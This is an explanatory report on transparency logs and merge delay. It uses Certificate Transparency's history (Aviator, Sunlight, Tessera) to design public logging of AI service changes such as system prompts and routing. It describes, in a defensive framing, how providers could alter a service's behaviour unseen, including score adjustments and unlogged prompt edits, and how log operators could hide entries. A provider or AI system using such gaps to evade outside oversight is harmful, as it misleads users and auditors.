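# How quickly changes to a deployed AI service should appear in a public log

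## What is merge delay, and why does it matter for an AI service?

A transparency log is a public list to which its operator can add entries, and anyone who checks it can detect whether an old entry has been deleted or altered. Merge delay is the time between when the log receives a new entry and when that entry appears in the published list. For an AI service, the entries would record changes to anything that determines the service's behaviour. Suppose an engineer edits a chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) at 10:00, and the new prompt reaches users at 10:05. The change might appear in the log at 10:06 or the next day. Until it does, users get answers under an instruction that outsiders can't find in the log.

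Engineers built the first large public logs for website certificates, in a scheme called Certificate Transparency. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* describes how such logs later spread to firmware, software packages and AI models. Logging the whole configuration of an AI service is still mostly a proposal. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. They found that none lets outsiders verify that the system answering requests is the one described in the company's safety documents. They propose that providers log changes to prompts, classifiers, routing and similar components "within a fixed reporting window". The length of that window depends partly on how logs work.

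### A four-entry log, worked by hand

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same input always gives the same digest, but moving even one comma in a system prompt gives an unrelated one. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the original specification, uses SHA-256, whose digests are 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. A provider can therefore publish only the digest of a prompt (a hash-only entry), keep the text private and later prove which text it meant.

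A Merkle tree condenses many hashes into one. For example, a log might have four entries from one morning: a lower classifier threshold, a new routing rule, the 10:00 prompt edit and an update to the serving code. To keep the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, we give the entries the two-digit hashes 12, 47, 85 and 33 and replace SHA-256 with a toy rule. The rule combines two hashes by adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits.

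- Threshold and routing rule: 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, which gives 65.
- Prompt edit and serving code: 3 × 85 + 7 × 33 = 486, which gives 86.
- Both pairs together: 3 × 65 + 7 × 86 = 797, which gives 97, the root hash.

If the operator later rewrites the prompt entry, its hash changes, say from 85 to 19. The second pair then gives 88 and the root becomes 11. Anyone who kept the number 97 can see that something in the list has changed. Keeping it matters: as Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* points out, an operator could otherwise recompute the whole tree around an altered entry, and an auditor would have nothing to compare it with. (The toy rule is easy to cheat, since it has only a hundred possible results. SHA-256 has 2^256.)

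A checkpoint is the log's signed statement of its size and root hash, in this case "four entries, root 97". The specification *tlog cosignature* gives an example from a log of 20,852,163 entries. Apart from the signatures, the example has three lines: the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash.

An inclusion proof shows that a checkpoint covers a particular entry. For the prompt edit, the proof is two numbers, 33 and 65. To check it, a person hashes the entry to get 85, combines 85 with 33 to get 86, combines 65 with 86 to get 97, and compares the result with the checkpoint. They don't need the other three entries. The proof has at most one hash per level of the tree, so for the log of 20.9 million entries it has no more than 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

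All this assumes that everyone sees the same tree. An operator could keep two, one for users and one for inspectors, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that a log can evade their auditing this way. Witnesses are meant to prevent this. They are independent parties that countersign a checkpoint after checking that the log has only grown. Suppose a fifth entry arrives with hash 20. The new root is 3 × 97 + 7 × 20 = 431, or 31, and a witness that remembers the old root, 97, needs only the number 20 to confirm that the new tree extends the old one. If users accept only checkpoints with enough witness signatures, it is hard for an operator to get a second tree accepted.

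Witnesses do not read the entries. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness could not tell whether the firmware on record was legitimate. A monitor reads the entries. It downloads all of them, because a log operator's search page can leave out results, then recomputes the root, compares it with the checkpoint and keeps requesting newer checkpoints. For an AI service, the monitor might be a regulator, a large customer or a research group that compares each new prompt with the previous one.

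### What a hash of the weights leaves out

Hashing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is a natural first step towards identifying which version of an AI service is running. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing system, the provider publishes a hash commitment to its reference model at deployment. That commitment covers one component of the service, but Abraham and Bucknall list others that a provider can change without changing the weights: system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, access to tools, routing between models, and the amount of computation allowed per request.

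Such changes can matter to users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant in spring 2026 to three of them. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle, but a bug made the code do so on every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful. On April 16 it added a system prompt line that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic attributes none of these problems to the weights, so a hash of the weights of Opus 4.6, a model that all three changes affected, would presumably have stayed the same throughout.

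There is also a general argument that a model's weights do little to determine a service's answers. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and serving code can adjust the scores before that conversion. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that a suitable adjustment can produce any probability distribution over the words to which the model gives some chance. The adjustment adds to each score the logarithm of the ratio of the desired probability to the model's own. For example, if a model would recommend brands A and B half the time each, adding 0.47 to A's score and subtracting 0.92 from B's makes the service recommend A 80% of the time without changing the weights. Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider does this, but someone who sees only the answers cannot tell such an adjustment from a new model.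 Camargo proposes a manifest with separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the retrieval setup, the sampling settings and the other runtime policies. If log entries took that form, a monitor could see which component had changed even if its content stayed private.

### Seven times for one change

A change could be considered logged at any of several times. The table shows them for the 10:00 prompt edit, using invented times for a log of moderate speed.

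| Event | Time | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 10:02 | A reviewer inside the company accepts the edit |
| Activation | 10:05 | The new prompt first affects a response to a user |
| Submission | 10:20 | The provider sends the entry to the log |
| Receipt | 10:20 | The log returns a signed acknowledgement |
| Inclusion in the tree | 10:45 | The log's software computes a root that covers the entry |
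| Publication of a checkpoint | 10:50 | Outsiders can verify that the entry is in the log |
| First sight by a monitor | 11:10 | Somebody outside the company reads it |

Approval time is a poor substitute for activation time. At about 3:15 in the morning on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot without authorization, according to a company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The new prompt directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. A log that took its entries from an approval system would have missed this change. Even an approved change may go live for a small pilot group long before it reaches everyone. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for records that link the approved version to where and when it ran, so that a reviewer can tell a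 pilot from a full deployment. Activation time is the moment of the first affected response, so it falls at the start of the pilot.

In Certificate Transparency, a log must immediately return a receipt called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT is a promise to include the certificate within the maximum merge delay (MMD), the longest merge delay the log commits to, though it is easy to mistake for publication itself. Ayer's slides *Certificate Transparency*, from a time when every log had a 24-hour MMD, list issuing an SCT and never logging the certificate among the ways a log can misbehave. Until the entry is in a published checkpoint, an outsider who holds a receipt can rely only on the operator's promise.

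Even an entry that is in the tree may not be published yet. *Tessera*, transparency-dev's software library for building logs, handles inclusion and publication as separate steps. A new entry first waits in memory to be batched with others, and a crash at that point loses it. The software then assigns the entry a permanent position and later computes the tree hashes that cover it. A further process signs a checkpoint, collects any witness signatures the operator requires, and makes the checkpoint public. If too few witnesses respond, no checkpoint is published, however quickly the earlier steps ran. According to the Tessera documentation, an entry is published only when a public checkpoint covers it. It makes sense to measure merge delay up to that point, because nobody outside can verify the entry before then.

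A public log can help stop a problem quickly only if someone is watching it. Ayer, who runs a certificate monitor called Cert Spotter, describes one such case in *The Story Behind Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime* (2023). At 15:41 on June 15, 2023, the monitor began sending alerts about faulty certificates from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority. Ayer reported the problem at 15:52, and by 16:08 the authority had stopped issuing certificates. This took 27 minutes from the first alert, even with an expert who dropped other work to investigate. If nobody had read the log until the next month, the same entries would have been useful only for working out what had gone wrong.

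### Merge delay and the exposure window

On this timeline the merge delay runs from the receipt at 10:20 to the published checkpoint at 10:50, which is 30 minutes. The exposure window is the time during which a change affects users but outsiders cannot yet see it in the log. It starts at activation, so it lasts from 10:05 to 10:50, or 45 minutes. In general:

exposure window = (receipt time − activation time) + merge delay, or zero if that sum is negative.

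The bracket measures how late the provider was, and the merge delay measures how slow the log was. Either can be long while the other is short, as four versions of the same prompt edit show.

| Case | Activation | Receipt | Publication | Merge delay | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt submission, fast log | 10:05 | 10:01 | 10:04 | 3 minutes | None |
| The timeline above | 10:05 | 10:20 | 10:50 | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
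| Slow log, provider waits for it | 11:05 | 10:01 | 11:01 | 1 hour | None |
| Instant log, late submission | 10:05 | 18:05 | 18:05 | None | 8 hours |

The instant log has no merge delay, but users still experienced eight hours of unrecorded behaviour because the provider didn't submit the change until the end of the working day. There was no such gap with the log that takes an hour, because the provider held the change back until the checkpoint was published.

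Late submission was rarely a problem for Certificate Transparency. Under the original specification, a browser must reject a certificate that comes without a valid SCT, the log's receipt for a submission, so a website has little use for a certificate until somebody has submitted it. For those browsers, an honest log's maximum merge delay therefore also caps the exposure window. A chatbot user's software has no such check and accepts an answer whether or not the provider has submitted the prompt behind it to a log. If AI services adopted the same maximum merge delay, it would bind the log's operator, but the provider could still submit whenever it liked. To protect users, the time limit has to start when a change is activated.

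### An entry is a declaration

A log entry shows what the provider declared, but not that the declared configuration produced any given answer. As transparency.dev puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs", and an inclusion proof is valid whether the entry is true or false.

Certificates are also easier to check, because the certificate itself can be compared with what was logged. In June 2023, while rolling out a configuration change, Let's Encrypt logged advance copies of some certificates that differed from the versions it sent to customers. The signatures on the receipts covered the logged versions, so they didn't match the certificates customers had received, and Chrome and Safari refused all 645 of them. A chatbot's answer contains no comparable trace of the prompt, filter or routing rule used to produce it.

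Researchers have proposed ways to link an answer to the configuration that produced it. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, suggests a "route receipt" for every answer, recording details such as the model version, the service tier and any fallback to another model. Schmalbach examined eight platforms and serving systems and found parts of such a record but no complete one. A route receipt would still be the provider's own account. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims at a mathematical proof that a particular response came from a computation consistent, up to a small tolerance, with a committed set of weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer. Such a proof would link an answer to a configuration, and the log would show whether and when the provider had made that configuration public.

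Without such a link, outsiders have much better evidence for the end of the exposure window than for its start. Witnesses put their own clock time on each signature, which is good evidence of when an entry was public, but outsiders mostly have to take the provider's word for the activation time.

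## Why did Certificate Transparency allow 24 hours, and what went wrong?

Log operators settled on the 24-hour allowance by convention. The original specification, RFC 6962 (Laurie and colleagues), requires each log to commit to a maximum merge delay but gives no figure. Laurie and colleagues deliberately left the figure open again in version 2.0 (2021) so that operators could experiment. On an ordinary day operators needed far less than 24 hours, and the rest of the allowance was for days when something broke.

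### How the promise worked

Under RFC 6962, a new certificate normally goes through these steps:

1. The certificate authority prepares a precertificate, an advance copy with a marker that stops browsers from accepting it, and sends it to one or more logs.
2. Each log checks that the signatures on the precertificate lead back to an authority on its list. Anyone may submit, so this check keeps out spam.
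3. The log immediately returns its promise, the SCT, and the MMD starts to run.
4. The authority puts the SCTs inside the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the customer.
5. A browser that visits the customer's website checks the log's signature on the SCT. It does not contact the log.
6. At intervals, the log adds the waiting entries to its tree and signs a new checkpoint.
7. Once the MMD has passed, anyone who holds the SCT can ask for an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, the SCT is signed evidence that it broke its promise.

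The fourth step explains why logs made promises at all. An authority that embeds SCTs can't finish a certificate until it has them. Google's Aviator log, for example, usually took about an hour and a half to merge new entries. If it had answered only after merging, customers would have waited that long for a certificate. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, gives this as the reason for the design: an instant promise seemed better than slowing down issuance. (Aas was writing for Let's Encrypt, which runs logs as well as issuing certificates.)

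The 24-hour allowance left a period in which a bad certificate worked but nobody could find it. Suppose an attacker tricks an authority into issuing a certificate for a bank's website at 9:00 on Monday. Browsers accept it immediately because it carries valid SCTs. With Aviator's usual delay, the bank's monitor could find the certificate at about 10:30. But a log with a 24-hour MMD could leave it out of the tree until 9:00 on Tuesday without exceeding the limit, and the bank couldn't ask the authority to revoke it until then.

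The gap could reach two days. *Maximum Merge Delay* (Joyce, 2018) points out that RFC 6962 sets one deadline for adding an entry to the tree and a separate limit on the age of the newest published checkpoint. A log could sign a checkpoint covering the bank's certificate at 8:59 on Tuesday, hold it back, and publish it at 8:58 on Wednesday without breaking either rule. Joyce argued that the deadline should apply to publication, and Ayer agreed.

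Ben Laurie, the first author of both specifications, explained the long allowance in a 2016 mailing-list thread, Hadfield's *Google Aviator incident under investigation*. He wrote that merges usually took much less than 24 hours, so the MMD was really about the time available for repairs. He also mentioned privacy concerns about very fast merges. Version 2.0 describes one such concern, that a log could recognise individual readers by signing a new checkpoint for every request. It therefore has each log declare a maximum number of checkpoints per MMD.

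### Aviator runs out of time

Laurie was writing because Aviator had just used up its repair time. On Sunday, October 16, 2016, some high-volume clients sent it a large backlog of certificates over about six hours. They meant no harm, and Laurie confirmed that they were backfilling, which means submitting existing certificates in bulk. Aviator kept returning SCTs, as the specification required, faster than it could add the certificates to its tree, and its flood protection did not activate when expected. Hadfield reported for Google's log team that the merge delay rose from about 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours over three days.

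Five tree updates in a row missed the deadline for some or all of the entries they added. Going by the entry numbers in Hadfield's report, about 182,500 certificates were late. While engineers worked on the backlog, they stopped accepting precertificates for an hour and finished certificates for nearly five hours, without announcing it. All the late entries eventually got into the tree.

For the bank in the example, a delay of 26.2 hours would have meant finding the certificate at 11:12 on Tuesday instead of 9:00. Ryan Sleevi, who spoke for Chrome in the thread, thought the extra 2.2 hours mattered little. He pointed out that for about three and a half days, a website could keep showing browsers an old statement that its certificate was in good standing, so revocation already took longer than the overrun. That is a fair comparison of size, but the two delays add up, because nobody can request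 revocation of a certificate they haven't seen.

### Could a flooded log obey the rules?

Chrome's policy required a log to include each certificate within its MMD and to be available at least 99% of the time, which Google measured over a rolling 90 days. In April 2016, *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2016) had announced that a log called Certly.IO would be removed for falling below 99%.

Laurie argued that no log could be sure of both meeting the 24-hour deadline and staying available. If somebody submits valid certificates as fast as possible, the log must either accept them and fall behind or turn them away and become unavailable. Either would violate the policy, so he thought it unfair to punish Aviator.

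Sleevi replied that the policy already allowed for this. One percent of 90 days is 21.6 hours, and a log could refuse submissions for some of that time while it caught up. It could also limit the rate at which it accepted certificates, or temporarily stop accepting those from a particular authority. Laurie admitted that he hadn't thought of the last option. He preferred a rule that let an overloaded log return a "try again later" message to submitters.

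Another participant, Pierre Phaneuf, described a worse flood, in which anyone could collect the more than 40 million certificates in other logs and send them all to a new one. In the last of its five late updates, Aviator merged 171,000 entries in the 81 minutes since the previous update, or about 35 a second. At that speed, 40 million entries would take 13 days, far beyond both the MMD and the downtime budget. But Sleevi pointed out that 20 million certificates at 2 kilobytes each come to only 40 gigabytes, and asked why copying that much data should take more than a day. Matt Palmer, who was trying to raise money for independent logs, added that a new log could load the known certificates before it opened.

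Logs as slow as Aviator therefore did face Laurie's dilemma, but slow software caused it more than the rules did. Later rules made it easier to avoid. Version 2.0 explicitly lets a log temporarily reject otherwise acceptable submissions to protect itself from an attack. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* now lets logs refuse expired certificates, partly to prevent floods of old ones, and requires each new log to cover only certificates that expire within a set period.

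### The case for removing Aviator, and the case against

Chrome also had to decide whether to stop trusting Aviator. The decision was awkward because Google ran both the browser and the log.

Gervase Markham of Mozilla wanted Chrome to apply the policy as it stood and improve it afterwards. He argued that because Google had written the rules, it should hold its own logs to the highest standard. He joked that if Aviator stayed, missing the MMD would mean only that Chrome's staff would "frown at you a little bit". Peter Bowen quoted earlier messages in which Sleevi himself had treated a missed MMD as grounds for removal. Brian Smith thought 24 hours was already very generous. Chrome was about a year away from requiring SCTs for all new certificates, and he wanted to find out before then whether the web could cope with losing a popular log. Palmer worried about appearances because potential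 backers were already telling him that Certificate Transparency was just a Google project.

Several people who ran logs or certificate authorities argued for leniency. Rob Stradling of the certificate authority Comodo feared that removal would discourage other organisations from running logs, and asked, "If Google can't comply with the CT Policy, who can?" Tom Ritter suggested giving operators two or three chances when a failure did little damage to security.

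Sleevi noticed that strict enforcement would also reward concealment. Suppose a log is about to miss a deadline. It goes offline one second before the 24 hours are up, finishes the work, and comes back three hours later. On paper it has had three hours of permitted downtime and no missed deadline, although monitors saw the certificate just as late as they would have otherwise. If Chrome removed every log that openly missed its MMD, operators would learn to go offline first. (Palmer said he would count this as a missed deadline too, because nobody could have seen the entry in time.)

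Ayer used the same observation to propose counting overdue entries as downtime, so that a log would be removed only if its total uptime fell below 99%. Aviator's 2.2 hours would have used about a tenth of the downtime allowed. But Ayer also wanted a much shorter MMD, and Markham calculated that with a four-hour limit, Aviator would have been overdue for longer than the rule allowed.

Ayer also explained why an overloaded log should refuse submissions rather than queue them. If a log refuses a bad certificate, the certificate has no SCT from that log, and browsers won't accept it on the basis of that log. If the log accepts the certificate but delays the entry, browsers trust the certificate before its victim can see it. I think this is the most useful argument in the thread, because it shows that delay is the more harmful of Laurie's two violations, since it leaves the public exposed instead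 of making the submitter wait.

On November 14, Chrome announced that it had rejected zero tolerance and would keep Aviator on the approved list (Sleevi, 2016, *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*). Google's log team still agreed to freeze the log, to answer the suspicion of favouritism. Aviator would issue no new SCTs from December 1, though existing ones would still count (Sleevi, 2016, *Upcoming CT Log Shutdown*). However, Chrome would disqualify Aviator immediately if anyone found a promised certificate missing from the final tree.

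### Twenty-three failures in ten years

Later log failures support that distinction between late and missing entries. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log issued an SCT but never included the entry | 6 | 6 |
| The log included entries after the MMD | 5 | 0 |
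| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the signed tree | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody compromised the log's private key | 1 | 1 |

The one late-inclusion failure from 2016 is evidently Aviator, which Ayer counts as nonfatal even though Google froze it. The count omits how many logs were running each year, so it can't provide a failure rate. But late merging did not go away with experience, since one of the five cases was in 2024 and three were in 2025. Certificate volume had grown enormously by then. According to Aas, Let's Encrypt issued more certificates in a single day in 2025 than existed in total in 2013.

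Every log in the count that left out a promised entry went out of use, but none did so because an entry was late. The harm from a late entry is limited because once it is in the tree, monitors can find it, the bank can act, and anyone can work out how long the certificate was hidden. When an entry never appears, browsers go on accepting the certificate because its SCT is still valid, and no monitor of that log will ever see it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the operator lost the entry by accident or suppressed it to help an attacker. Sleevi compared this to showing different people different trees, the offence the system exists to expose.

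Some other fatal failures sound trivial but can't be repaired. In 2021 a single bit flipped in one entry of a log called Yeti 2022, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray (Ayer, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, alt-c, 2021). The operator had already signed a checkpoint with the wrong hash. The log had to close because the operator couldn't find a certificate to match that hash without breaking SHA-256, and couldn't sign a second root for a tree of the same size without contradicting the first.

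Even these failures did not affect people browsing the web. Browsers require SCTs from several logs, and they accept a certificate if at least one of those logs is still approved. SCTs from a retired log still count towards the total if the log was in good standing when it issued them. A browser maker can drop a log without breaking websites, so it is easier to be strict with logs.

### Waiting for the tree before answering

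Ayer traces many of the failures to what he calls asynchronous merging, the design choice that made instant SCTs possible. The log issues an SCT first and adds the certificate to its tree afterwards. He considers this the root cause of six failures and the likely cause of four more whose cause is unknown. Those ten appear to be the five late merges and five of the six missing entries. The sixth missing entry came from a corrupted database.

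The remedy is to return an SCT only after the log has signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the entry. If Aviator had worked this way, the backfilling clients would have had to wait for responses, which would have slowed them down or made them give up. There would have been no backlog of entries that had SCTs but had not been merged. A crash would also do less damage, because the log would not have issued SCTs for any certificates it lost.

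Ayer also recommends that operators stop keeping logs in databases, which he blames for six failures. Plain files are enough because a log never changes or deletes an entry, and databases are harder to recover when they break. In 2023, one recovery took three logs out of service for weeks. He also recommends using software that can survive configuration mistakes. Twice, operators damaged real logs by letting a test log share a signing key or storage with them.

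He estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. The lower figure matches the six failures he attributes to asynchronous merging plus the six he attributes to storage. Adding the four unknown cases and the two configuration mistakes gives 18. The measures would not have prevented failures caused by cosmic rays. This is one expert's judgement, and a few of the operators might disagree with it, but even the lower figure is more than half of the total.

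### From 24 hours to one minute

By 2025 a new kind of log, based on a design Filippo Valsorda suggested in 2023, was ready to replace the old ones. It publishes the tree as fixed files. Let's Encrypt's version, which uses software called Sunlight, holds each submission until the entry is in the tree. DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* on February 28 that Chrome would consider logs of this kind from April 1. Their MMD could be no longer than one minute, compared with the old convention of 24 hours.

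Luke Valenta, an engineer, asked why the one-minute limit wasn't zero. In the new design, each SCT contains the entry's position in the log, so the log must assign that position before it answers. Matthew McPherrin replied that a log could assign the position, return the SCT and publish the files a little later. DeBlasio added that even a log with no merge delay might look slightly behind to outsiders, since caches and networks take time to pass on new files. The one-minute limit allows for these delays. Chrome expects entries to be available almost in real time.

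DeBlasio had mentioned another advantage of a short MMD while thinking aloud in an earlier discussion, *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs in Chrome* (2024). It limits how many promised entries can go missing if a log suddenly stops publishing. At 35 certificates a second, about three million entries could go missing under a 24-hour MMD, but only 2,100 under a one-minute MMD.

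Logs could be fast under the old interface. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*, a critique by a company that runs a certificate search service, says the company's own RFC 6962 software has an MMD of zero. It argues that the new design can't match this in its usual form, because it separates reading from writing. Aas describes the new design as eliminating the MMD, but he seems to be talking about whether a log issues promises it has yet to fulfil, while MerkleMap seems to be talking about how soon a reader can see the result. On either account, the technology needed much less than 24 hours.

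At first, Chrome still required each certificate to have at least one SCT from an older RFC 6962 log, in case the new logs' untested software failed in several places at once. The rule also gave monitor operators time to support the new format. Without that support, their monitors would have missed certificates recorded only in new logs. DeBlasio (*Discussion*, November 2025) proposed dropping the requirement. By then, Chrome had approved new logs from three operators, running two different pieces of software. He expected that certificates without an SCT from an RFC 6962 log could work in every copy of Chrome from mid-March 2026 at the earliest.

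That requirement no longer applies. As of mid-2026, Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two different logs, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days. The logs can be of any type, but at least two operators must run them. Chrome and Apple both require new-style logs to add certificates within one minute.

The 24-hour rule has not quite disappeared. Apple still allows it for RFC 6962 logs, and when Chrome introduced the new type of log, it planned to keep accepting applications from the older type through at least 2026. But operators have been giving up the older type. Let's Encrypt scheduled the final shutdown of its RFC 6962 logs for February 28, 2026. Aas cited the risk of missing the MMD and yearly cloud costs close to seven figures.

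Chrome's written policy on lateness has also become stricter since Aviator. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, summarises the policy as 99% availability but 100% correctness, and counts meeting the MMD as part of correctness. A log may therefore be offline 1% of the time, but it is never supposed to be late. This is close to Ayer's advice that an overloaded log should turn submissions away. In practice, Chrome still reviews each violation individually before deciding how to respond.

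### What an AI provider could copy

We can only infer how far this history applies to AI services. The strongest lesson is probably that a log should issue a receipt only after adding the entry to the tree. Ayer's reasons for this aren't specific to certificates, and a provider's log could just as easily omit a prompt change it had promised to include. Treating late entries differently from missing ones also makes sense for an AI service, because the record is still complete if a prompt change is logged two hours late, but nobody can reconstruct what users were dealing with if it is never logged. A provider that sent each change to two independent logs could keep working when one failed.

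The main justification for a long delay does not apply to an AI provider's log. A certificate log serves many authorities and accepts submissions from strangers, so its operator can't control how much arrives or when. An AI provider's log might have only one submitter. Even if that provider changed its configuration every minute, it would produce 1,440 entries a day, which Aviator could have merged in about 41 seconds at the rate it managed while overloaded. If several providers shared a log, its operator could limit submissions to companies it knew. Operators would still need time to repair breakdowns, but they would hardly need a day to clear a backlog.

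The bigger difference is that browsers enforce certificate logging. If an overloaded log refuses a submission, the certificate authority has to get an SCT elsewhere before it can issue a certificate that browsers will accept, so refusing is safe. A system prompt works whether or not it is logged, so a provider could activate one that a log had refused. An outage that would only delay a certificate could therefore leave an AI service running with an unlogged change until the outage ended, unless the provider's deployment system held the change back.

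A missing entry would also be harder to catch. SCTs usually travel inside certificates, so every visitor to a website receives the log operator's promise to add the certificate and can check whether it was added. An AI provider would receive the log's receipt directly and would not need to show it to anyone, so users would have no proof that a missing entry should have been there.

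## How fast can a log publish an entry?

Current log software can publish an entry about a second after receiving it, or typically within ten seconds if witnesses have to countersign first. Hashing and signing take very little of that time. Most of the delay comes from batching, in which the log collects submissions for a short interval and then adds them to the tree together. The operator chooses the length of the interval.

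Batching saves work because each new version of the tree needs its own root, signature and file writes, however many entries it adds. If two entries with hashes 20 and 54 arrived at the four-entry log with root 97, adding them one at a time would mean signing a root of 31 for five entries and then a root of 57 for six. With batching, the log would first combine the new pair (3 × 20 + 7 × 54 = 438, shortened to 38). It would then combine that result with the old root, which is all it needs from the older entries in this case (3 × 97 + 7 × 38 = 557, shortened to 57), and sign only 57.

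### Sunlight's one-second cycle

Sunlight, the software behind Let's Encrypt's newer certificate logs, adds a batch every second. Valsorda (2023), in *The Sunlight CT log*, describes a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. New submissions wait in a pool in memory. When the second is up, the software sets that pool aside and opens an empty one.
2. It gives each waiting entry the next free position in the log.
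3. It packs the entries and their hashes into files and uploads them to durable storage.
4. It computes the new root and signs a checkpoint.
5. It saves the checkpoint in a small private database, but only if the checkpoint already there is the one it expects.
6. It uploads the checkpoint to public storage, which publishes the entries.
7. It sends each submitter a receipt that includes the entry's position.

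This order limits the damage from a crash. If the server stops before it uploads the files, the pool is lost, but nobody holds a receipt for anything in it, so the submitters know to try again. If it stops just after the upload, storage may contain stray entries that no checkpoint covers, and readers can ignore them. If it stops between saving the checkpoint and publishing it, the restarted server finds the newer checkpoint in its database and continues from there.

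The condition on the database protects against a different accident, in which an operator starts two copies of the same log. Without it, the copies could sign different trees, which is fatal for a certificate log. With it, one copy's update fails. (In August 2024, Valsorda (2024) announced a two-step version of the procedure that should cope better with misbehaving storage.)

*The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) gave an average of about 700 milliseconds per submission and a maximum of 1.5 seconds when Sunlight launched. If submissions arrive at random moments, they wait half a second on average for the next batch, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for the rest of the cycle. The same arithmetic predicts that three quarters of submissions finish within 0.95 seconds (0.75 seconds of waiting plus 0.2), and Let's Encrypt measured about one second on its new log.

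Let's Encrypt's new Sunlight log takes about ten times as long to respond to a submission as its old log, which finished three quarters of submissions within about 100 milliseconds. The new log responds only once the entry is in the tree, whereas the old log returned a promise to add the entry, which could follow hours later. According to *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation*, Let's Encrypt accepts the extra wait because it removes one of the more common ways for a log to fail. McPherrin's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* reports that Let's Encrypt ran three such logs for a year and sent them all of its own certificates, which were most of the world's publicly trusted ones. A single server comfortably handled the submissions to each log.

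### Reading without a database

Sunlight also changed how people read a log. Under the old interface, a reader asked the log's server for a particular proof, and the server looked up the answer in a database. Let's Encrypt's database sometimes became overloaded when several readers tried to download the whole log. Let's Encrypt could limit the readers' speed, but then monitors would take longer to find bad certificates.

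The new interface consists of plain files called tiles, each holding up to 256 entries or 256 hashes from one level of the tree. A reader downloads the tiles it needs and works out the proof itself. Valsorda calculates that this takes at most five tiles, or 40 kilobytes, even for a log with 30 times the certificate traffic of 2023. A full tile never changes, so a web cache can keep it indefinitely. Only the checkpoint has to be fresh. If a cache kept it for an hour, readers could wait up to an hour longer to see new entries.

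The design makes submissions somewhat less reliable because each log has only one server to accept them. Ben Laurie, who liked the design overall, objected in the launch discussion that if this server goes down, "this is not a log, it's a record of an ex-log". Valsorda had already argued there that simple systems are often easier to restart, and that certificate authorities can submit to another log while the server is down. An AI provider could do that only if it had arranged to use a second log.

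### Where Tessera can lose an entry

Tessera, transparency-dev's library for building logs, divides the work that Sunlight does in one cycle into sequencing (assigning a position), integration (adding the entry to the tree) and publishing. The effect of a crash depends on which stage the entry has reached. The first two rows below come from transparency-dev's documentation, and the third follows from how the stages work together.

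| Where the entry is when the software crashes | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| In memory, waiting for its batch | It is lost, and the provider must submit it again |
| Sequenced but not integrated | It keeps its position, and the log integrates it after restarting |
| Integrated but not published | It stays in the tree, and the next public checkpoint covers it |

By default, transparency-dev's library closes a batch when it has 256 entries or when its first entry has waited 250 milliseconds (source code, *append_lifecycle.go*). A separate timer starts a new checkpoint every ten seconds. On cloud storage, the program that submitted an entry can therefore learn the entry's position several seconds before anyone outside can verify it.

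Because of this gap, a programmer could mistakenly write a deployment tool that reports a prompt edit as being in the public log when it has only been assigned a position. To avoid this, the program can use Tessera's publication awaiter, which makes it wait until a public checkpoint covers the entry. Positions start from zero, so the fifth entry has position 4, and the awaiter releases the program once a checkpoint covers at least five entries. The program can then give the provider an inclusion proof.

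Boneff and Ng (2025), in *Running production-grade logs safely with Tessera*, call promises of inclusion, such as SCTs, "BAD" and tell designers of new systems not to use them. Their slides give little argument beyond the principle that a log should commit to data before it answers, but missing and late entries in Certificate Transparency support their advice. A Tessera position is safer than an SCT from an old-style log because the entry survives a crash, but the position still can't show an outsider that the entry is public.

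Tessera does not guarantee the order of entries within a batch, so if an engineer edits a prompt and reverts it 100 milliseconds later, the log may list the reversal first. Putting a serial number in each entry would fix that. Entries also have a default limit of 65,535 bytes, so a provider with a longer prompt would have to log a hash and publish the text somewhere else.

Capacity should not be a problem, even for a provider that changes its configuration every minute. In transparency-dev's *Tessera Storage Performance*, the weakest setup, a free cloud machine that also ran its own database, handled about 300 entries a second. Average integration times in these tests ranged from 0.6 to 6 seconds, but the testers were submitting hundreds or thousands of entries a second. Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* quotes IPng Networks, a Swiss network company that reached 18,000 entries a second.

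### What witnesses add

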